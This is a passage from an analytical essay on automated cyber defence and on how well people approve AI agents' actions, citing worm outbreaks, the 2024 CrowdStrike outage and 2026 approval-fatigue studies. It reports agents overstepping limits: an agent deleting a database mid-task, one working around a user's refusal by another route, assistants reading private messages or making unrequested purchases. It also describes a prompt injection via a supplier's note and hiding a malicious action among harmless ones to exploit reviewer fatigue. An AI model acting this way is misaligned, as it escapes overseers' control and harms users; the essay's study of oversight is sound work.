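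A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody opening a file or clicking a link. The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate of about 130-fold per minute. Their longer study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in total.

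Slammer spread so fast because it did not wait for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to contact each address and wait for an answer before infecting the machine there, and the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer fitted into a single short message, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. This traffic overloaded networks, even though the worm had no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals.

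People reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering out Slammer's messages within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. The filter was unusually safe because few important services used the same channel as Slammer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* warns that if the worm had used the channel for web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

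Administrators did have time to decide whether to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, which had come out about six months earlier and protected anyone who installed it. This fits Drexler's distinction between fast tactics and slow strategy, but the earlier time to decide did not help those who had not installed the patch by the night of the attack.

### How quickly containment must begin

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated a worm like Code Red attacking 360,000 vulnerable machines to find out how soon defenders must react to keep it to 1 percent of those machines over 24 hours. It compared two methods. Address blacklisting blocks each machine once defenders know that the worm has infected it, and content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code.

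Blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes. Suppose that an infected machine tries r addresses a second at random, and that N of the internet's 2^32 addresses (about 4.3 billion) belong to vulnerable machines. Early in the outbreak it finds new victims at the rate

β = r × N / 2^32.

If defenders need a time R to block the machine, it infects about β × R others first. The outbreak dies out if

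β × R < 1.

The simulated worm scanned 10 addresses a second and took 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If defenders take longer than that to block an infected machine, it infects more than one other on average, and the worm keeps spreading.

Content filtering gave defenders two hours to respond, because a single description of the worm stops every copy. But for a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, they had two minutes. Slammer's doubling time implies that each infected machine found a new victim about every 12 seconds, so blacklisting would have had to block each machine faster than that. To hold Slammer to 1 percent of the 75,000 machines it infected, defenders would have had to start content filtering within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

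These times assume that everyone on the internet takes part in the filtering. Moore and colleagues also simulated filtering by only the 100 best-connected networks, which covered 99.7 percent of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected 18 percent of the vulnerable machines, even if the filters reacted in less than a second. Past a certain point, reacting faster did not help because the worm could go around the filters.

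Human administrators were far slower. After Code Red struck, most machines went unrepaired for 16 days. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to start automatically, within minutes. They thought this might be possible because recognising a worm is much easier than understanding the flaw it uses, let alone writing a repair.

They also discussed a standing limit, proposed by the researcher Matthew Williamson, on how quickly each computer may contact new addresses. If every machine had such a limit, it could slow a worm's spread by up to a factor of ten without much effect on ordinary use. The worm would still grow exponentially, but defenders who would otherwise have 20 minutes to block an infected machine would have more than three hours.

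### Which decisions defenders automated

Over the next two decades, defenders automated one kind of decision after another.

| Defence | Decision automated | Decision left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Whether to let a file or connection through | What the rules are, and whether to block or only warn |
| Automatic isolation | Whether to cut off a machine or account | Which machines to exempt, and when to reconnect |
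| DARPA's 2016 contest | Every move during the match | How to design the system beforehand |
| DARPA's 2025 contest | Where the flaws are and how to repair them | Whether a real project accepts the repair |
| Agent-run security operations | Which alarms matter, and sometimes the first response | What the agents may do alone, and most drastic steps |

Blocking came first, in antivirus programs and firewalls. Isolation goes further because it cuts off a machine that somebody is using. Microsoft's security software, for example, can disconnect a computer or disable an account when several signs together point to an attack in progress. Security analysts can reverse either action afterwards.

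DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested how much more machines could do in its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems defended their own copies of a set of programs and attacked their rivals' copies, with no human help once the match had begun. A system lost points when it took a program offline to install a repair, and lost more if the repair slowed or broke the program, so it had to decide whether each repair was worth making. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

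By August 2025 machines had become much better at repairing software. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of these flaws, repaired 43, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. *Internet Quarantine* had estimated that designing, developing and testing a repair would take days. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the programs' human maintainers decided what to do about those.

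Companies now use AI agents in their security operations centres, where staff watch for intrusions. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike introduced an agent that sorts real alarms from false ones, within limits that each customer sets. The company says the agent agrees with its human analysts more than 98 percent of the time. But most alarms are routine, so an agent could reach that figure while doing badly on the few that experts find difficult.

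### How fast intruders move now

Most figures on how fast intruders move come from companies that sell protection against them. A common measure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Its 2018 report gave an average of almost two hours.

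*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives more recent figures from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, who said that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, compared with dozens an hour for a human attacker. CrowdStrike used to advise customers to detect an intruder within a minute, investigate within ten and put things right within an hour. Meyers now calls that rule "kind of dead" because the average intruder reaches a second machine in half an hour.

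| Event | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest move to a second machine, 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| Complete attack by an AI agent on a decoy machine | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon (vendor) |
| Average move to a second machine, 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| Fastest cases from first access to stolen data | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks (vendor) |

These vendors have a reason to publicise their most alarming cases, and they sometimes get them wrong. Palo Alto Networks described an intrusion in which AI agents did in under ten hours work that the company thought would have taken people about two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) checked the account in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* ("Ten hours, five agents, no zero-day") and found errors. The company had added a correction that the case was not a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt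 a victim's files and demand money. Rapid7, another vendor, reports that people still run most of the attacks it tracks.

On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit whose volunteers report security flaws. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent gained full control of one system within seconds. According to Columbus, DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, then took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the intruder.

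Noticing the attack therefore took about 1 percent of the 28 hours. Most of the rest went on gathering the volunteers, who had to meet in person, and on planning and carrying out the containment. A company with paid staff on duty should respond faster, but Knight Capital's traders also noticed their problem almost at once and then spent 45 minutes trying to understand it. If DIVD's software had isolated the affected system as soon as the alarm went off, the volunteers could have met with much less at stake. The isolation would still have come too late to save that system, and perhaps others the agent had already reached.

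Staffing around the clock helps only up to a point. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A company that can answer yes is better prepared than many, but intruders take less than an hour on average to move from the first compromised machine to others, according to CrowdStrike.

### When the defence does the damage

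Acting without asking can also do harm. The most expensive example began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers that its software protects. The machines crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed by then, more than 100 times as many as Slammer was known to have infected.

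CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But this file only described new signs of attack for the program to look for, and CrowdStrike sent such files to every customer at once to give attackers less time to use a new technique. An automatic checker should have caught the mistake, but a bug in the checker let the file through.

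The 78-minute response was quick for humans, but it did not undo the damage, because computers that crashed on starting often could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to go to many of the computers and delete the file by hand, which took some companies days.

A small first stage would have done little harm by comparison. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of those machines and watched for the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have failed. The other customers would have waited a little over an hour longer for protection against one set of attack techniques. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers delay them.

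Rushed repairs became a wider worry in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies saw no sign of an attack or of a link between the failures. The clearest connection to rushed repairs was at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems there had not come back up after staff installed repairs for security flaws, though the NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance.

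Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought hurried patching was probably a major factor in the outages overall. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. But Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Months of gradual installation had not revealed the defect, so slower patching would not have prevented every failure that week.

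### Why isolation suits automation

Software can isolate a machine, patch it or strike back at the attacker without waiting for a person. These responses differ in how much harm they do if the software is wrong.

Isolation affects one machine or account. If the alarm was false, an analyst can reconnect the machine with its programs and files unchanged. The software doesn't have to know how the intruder got in or what the intruder wants, so it can act on much less evidence than a repair requires. The machine can stay isolated until somebody has time to examine it. Isolation is therefore a good holding action, and a company can safely automate it first.

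A patch changes the machine itself, including parts that other programs depend on. If the machine no longer starts, it may be impossible to remove the patch. The same patch tends to go to thousands of similar machines, so if it breaks one it may break them all. AI can now write a patch in under an hour, but a hospital still needs to find out whether its laboratory software will run once the patch is installed.

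Striking back is worse still, because attackers usually work through computers they have taken over from somebody else. An automatic counterattack may therefore hit another victim, and nobody can reverse that. Well-meant interventions can also go wrong. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that entered computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic overloaded networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy.

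The cost rule for asking explains why a company can isolate laptops on weak evidence. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50 in lost work, and an intruder who spreads while the software waits for an answer costs $500,000. It is worth isolating the laptop at once if the chance of a real intrusion is more than 1 in 10,000, so the great majority of alarms can be false. If the machine runs a production line and isolating it costs $100,000, the chance must be more than 20 percent.

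Many small isolations can still add up to an outage if the software is faulty or an attacker triggers false alarms. To limit the damage, the company could let the software isolate up to ten machines an hour and require a person's approval for any more. But against a worm as fast as Slammer, the software would reach that limit in seconds and have to wait for approval while the worm spread. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether an outage or a spreading worm would be worse.

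### Hospitals, pipelines and power plants

In some organisations, isolation means disconnecting many machines and takes a long time to undo. According to a review Ireland's public health service, the HSE, commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC, an employee opened a malicious attachment on 18 March 2021. On 31 March the antivirus program on that computer detected tools that ransomware gangs often use, but the HSE had set it to report threats without blocking them. The attackers stayed in the network until 14 May, when they encrypted systems across the service. The HSE then shut down all its computer systems to contain them. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and recovery took about four months.

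The shutdown and the wait before it both did a good deal of harm. Isolating one office computer in March would have inconvenienced one employee. By May the HSE could no longer tell which machines were safe, so it had to cut off all of them. Early isolation matters most in a hospital because late isolation does so much harm there.

This still leaves machines that a hospital can't disconnect even for a few minutes, such as a system that shows patients' heart rates at the nurses' station. Software should not isolate these without asking, but it could take a narrower step, such as cutting the system's link to the internet while keeping its link to the ward. Somebody who knows the ward has to work out beforehand which links patients depend on, since there will be no time during an attack.

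Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, had no response it trusted short of a full shutdown. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that an employee found a ransom note just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. By 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline because they feared the attackers might get from the office computers to the pipeline's controls. The decision took people about an hour. Restarting the pipeline took until 12 May, and by then petrol stations in several states had run out of fuel.

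Operators can usually shut down a power plant safely, but other people depend on its electricity, and several plants shutting down over the same alarm could cause a blackout. Trading firms did the same kind of damage in the 2010 flash crash, when each paused its own trading. Disconnecting the plant's offices from its control room is a better step to automate, provided that the operators can run the plant without the offices. They can then still decide whether to stop generating, and will have more time to do so.

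### More flaws than people can fix

In 2026 defenders also ran short of capacity to review software flaws. AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to confirm each one is real, decide how urgent it is and test the repair. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. By the middle of that month, researchers and companies had publicly disclosed about 100,000 flaws across all software.

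That is about 310 a day. If a company's staff spent five minutes on each to see whether it affected them, the reading alone would take nearly 26 hours a day, or more than three people working eight hours each, every day of the week. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that Palo Alto Networks has warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle their workload. The company sells tools for such teams, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

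Only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, or 1.4 percent, were known to have been used in a real attack. That is about four a day, few enough for one person to examine in a morning. Both sides of the dispute about human control could cite these numbers, since people can't review every flaw but could review the few known to have been exploited. But a flaw is counted as exploited only after somebody has used it against a victim, and some attacks go unnoticed. Rapid7 found that attackers exploit serious flaws within three days on average, so a defender who waits for proof may be among the first victims.

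Publishing a repair also starts a race, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Google has reported that attackers now use AI for this. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told The Straits Times that AI helps defenders more than attackers. She now works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but DARPA's 2025 contest gives her claim some support, since the AI systems repaired most of the flaws they found.

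If writing patches is no longer the slow part, testing them is, and AI can help with that too. The rewrite of Bun relied on tests that ran far faster than anyone could read the code. Most companies have nothing like Bun's tests for the old systems they depend on, and the surest way to find out whether a patch breaks one is to install it somewhere.

A company can often switch off a vulnerable feature, or block outside access to it, until its staff have tested the patch. This avoids both installing an untested patch tonight and leaving the flaw open for a week. Software could do this automatically within minutes of a warning. Customers would lose the feature for a few days, which is tolerable for a file-sharing page but much less so for a bank's payments.

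## Approval at high volume: how well people judge what they are shown

People can answer a question poorly even when it reaches them promptly and they aren't busy. The worked example of the rule for when to ask set q, the chance that a person catches the mistake, at 1. Psychologists have measured something close to q since the 1940s, and in 2026 several teams measured it for people who approve the actions of AI agents.

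### Watching for something rare

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. After half an hour they were about 10 percent less accurate, and their accuracy kept falling slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect, so telling users to check their AI agents' work carefully may not help either.

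Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when in doubt, or stop looking. In a 1969 experiment that varied the share of signals from 2 to 36 percent, people detected a higher proportion of them when they were more common. Most of what an agent does is harmless, so its reviewer works near the low end of that range, where people miss more.

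Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied these findings to people who supervise industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is working correctly. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who switches from other work to answer an agent's question has had no such preparation.

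An approval prompt stops the work, so people can't overlook it as they could a signal on Mackworth's dial. The greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. When the prompt appears, the agent has already chosen a command, and approving it is the quickest way to continue.

### When most alarms are false

Security analysts have faced this problem for years. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, and 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. Checking these alarms is tedious, and analysts can become desensitised to them. In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card details. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could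 have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects people's judgment. Volunteers recruited at a university, some from computer security courses, each judged 50 alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The second group took about 40 percent longer. When its members flagged an alarm as a real attack, they were typically right 33 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the first group.

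Most of that drop comes from the mix of alarms rather than from worse judgment. Someone who wrongly flags a fifth of false alarms will flag five out of 25 but nearly nine out of 43, and the second group had only seven real attacks among its alarms. Even if both groups had judged equally well, the 80 percent would have fallen to about 40. The typical participant caught about 85 percent of the real attacks in either group, with no statistically significant difference between them. False alarms took up participants' time and led to many needless investigations, but there was no clear sign that they made people miss attacks. However, the sessions lasted under an hour, and participants had no other tasks.

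### One dangerous command

People who approve an agent's commands are usually trying to get something else done. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 testers whom a research vendor had paid to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

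People blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, the AI reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | AI reviewer blocked it | AI reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
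| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the AI reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the AI reviewer missed, although one argument for keeping a person involved is that people will notice what an AI overlooks. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people as well.

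Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewer's block rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the quickest to click, fatigue would explain less of the difference. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers failed to block five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

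The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless click could not harm them, and a developer with a live database to protect might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual. The study used a single, obviously dangerous command, so it provides little evidence about how people would handle a subtle one. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the AI reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier test on employees' ordinary actions suggests the number is small.

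Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in a post announcing that the product would become the default. Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

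### What such an answer is worth

With q at 0.136, asking in the earlier example saves

0.136 × 0.02 × $10,000 ≈ $27

instead of $200. It still costs $35, so the agent should not ask. After 50 prompts, when q is about 0.05, asking saves only $10. To be worth consulting, the person would have to catch at least 17.5 percent of mistakes, slightly more than the testers managed at their best.

If an AI reviewer has already checked the step, a person's approval adds even less. The testers caught six commands in 1,053 that the AI reviewer missed, which makes their approval worth about $1.14 in this example. With the same 2 percent chance of a mistake, it would be worth $35 only if the possible loss were above about $307,000. Some decisions do risk that much, since a company's only copy of its customer records could easily be worth more, but an agent that followed the rule would very rarely ask people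 who judge this badly.

### Three percent of prompts, 39 percent of plans

People object to an agent's plan much more often than to its permission prompts. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Some designers already use plan approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a system called ACE that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about the whole plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan, then again when its changes are ready.

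Rejection rates alone do not show that people judge better when software asks them less often about larger things. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 1 percent of commands, so a 3 percent rejection rate could be too high. Anthropic also does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad.

One likely reason for the gap is that users often reject a plan in order to change it, and little is lost because the agent has not started. Refusing a command interrupts work already under way and may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that one software practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The study also suggests that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they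 trust the agent more.

A plan also makes misunderstandings easy to spot, because users know what they wanted. Judging a command, by contrast, takes technical knowledge and often facts about the system that the approval prompt leaves out. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their work with coding agents. When asked why they stepped in, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

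The same survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are no more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers had used agents.

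*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests more directly the effect of asking people less often. 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

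| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person wrote rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

People did not judge better when they saw fewer prompts. In the second group, the AI had already removed most of the routine questions, so seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach. People still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. In the third group, participants could have chosen "allow" or "never" in advance for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

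Eighteen decisions in about 11 minutes are too few to tire anybody, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day. Some participants may also have been happy to have the lounge pass. But the experiment counts against the idea that people will judge well as long as software doesn't ask too often.

Another weakness of approving plans is that a plan describes what the agent intends at the start. The PocketOS agent decided on its deletion only when it ran into trouble partway through a routine job. Approving plans is a good way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but a cap or an AI reviewer must still handle what the agent does along the way.

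### What the prompt leaves out

One problem is that prompts can leave out information people need to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

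*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the raw invoices.

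They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of events | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
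| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the effect seemed to help further, but with so few participants that difference could be chance. Volunteers who saw the short description approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests because they lacked the facts, not because they were tired, since each made only 12 decisions. Citigroup's trader had the opposite problem, with the one important warning lost among 711.

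In the $200 example, asking is worth $90 if the person catches 45 percent of mistakes and $152 if they catch 76 percent. Both are well above the $35 cost, so the case against asking depends heavily on Anthropic's 13.6 percent figure. The experiments differ too much in difficulty for a strict comparison, but people did far better when judging requests was their whole task and a good share of the requests were bad. A company could employ reviewers who do nothing else. Raising the share of bad requests they see is harder, because something has to pick out the doubtful ones beforehand. Better prompts also take about twice as long to read, so each reviewer can answer fewer.

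### A reviewer who tires

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* works out what fatigue would do to a policy of asking about everything. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C questions, then becomes less reliable with each further one. After ℓ questions, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Suppose the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25 questions. The 45th question is 20 over capacity, so the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches is r = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and four out of ten get through. From the 65th question on, r stays at 0.2.

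Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. An AI gave each action a risk score, and the agent asked a person about any action that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets the agent take more of the dangerous actions without asking, while lowering it tires the reviewer with more requests.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
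|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 questions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 questions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Attackers could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a guard that asked for approval of 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that asked for approval of 26 percent kept stopping it until there were about 100 harmless ones.

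This is a simulation, and Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from people. If reliability is assumed to fall steeply enough, asking about everything must do worse than asking about some things. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands early on.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Turan's conclusion. Suppose people catch 17 percent of dangerous commands when they see few prompts and 5 percent when they see many, and that the number of prompts causes the difference. Asking about a short list is safer than asking about everything if the list includes more than 5/17, or 29 percent, of the dangerous commands. Even a mediocre filter could do that, so the conclusion may well hold for real people. But even if the list included every dangerous command, these reviewers would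 catch only 17 percent of them.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge described a decline that is slower than fatigue and that rest would not cure. Operators who only watch a process lose the skill to run it, and they are asked to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work all day gets less practice at weighing evidence and working through problems, skills that good approval requires.

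They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and assess AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later reviewers less careful.

The evidence for lost skill is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research about automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and studies of people using AI for other tasks, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how a person's judgment changes over a year of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user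 to approve an action during a long, fast-moving task. The difference is real, but it has more to do with how hard the job is than with whether people get worse at it.

They suggest that software ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, or group related changes so that people can judge them together. They also suggest that employers enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves an action does not benefit from it. Breaks have the best supporting evidence, going back to Mackworth. But breaks and practice without AI both take time. Spending two hours of an eight-hour day on them would reduce the daily total for a reviewer who can answer 30 questions an hour from 240 to 180.

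Another remedy is to plant known errors among the requests and see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. Ten errors would be enough for a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would find about five, and one like Anthropic's testers would find one or two. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers could reduce that risk by telling reviewers which errors were planted right after each check. Telling them would also provide feedback, which helped Mackworth's watchers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are a form of surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

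Bainbridge also worried that automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had typically used agents for only a year, so most probably learned to program by writing code themselves. People who learn the job by approving an agent's work may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

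## Whether an AI can tell which decisions need a person

Even a rested, skilled reviewer can't answer a question the AI never asks. Optimists expect questions to become rare, which will help only if the AI still asks the ones that matter. The theorems on asking for help describe idealised learners, so they don't show how well today's agents choose their questions.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

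Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when the agent stopped or the user interrupted it. Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. This sample covered more kinds of work, but Anthropic had to judge each action separately and could not reconstruct the sequence it belonged to.

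Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. This suggests some ability to detect difficulty, though complex tasks also have more points where a question could arise. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
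|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing login details or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was to ask for approval, the kind of question that might have saved PocketOS's database. The agent stopped far more often to offer options, much as Drexler hoped AI advisers would. When users interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32 percent) was to correct it or supply technical context it lacked. In some of those cases, the agent could have asked first.

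As users gained experience, they let the agent run without any approvals more often, from about 20 percent of the time in their first 50 sessions to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which leaves more to the agent's own judgment about when to stop.

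Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions in the customer sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the earlier fleet, which takes 1,000 actions an hour, would take eight irreversible ones an hour, and the reviewer in the queue model can answer 30 requests in that time. If the estimate is right, this is good evidence for the optimists.

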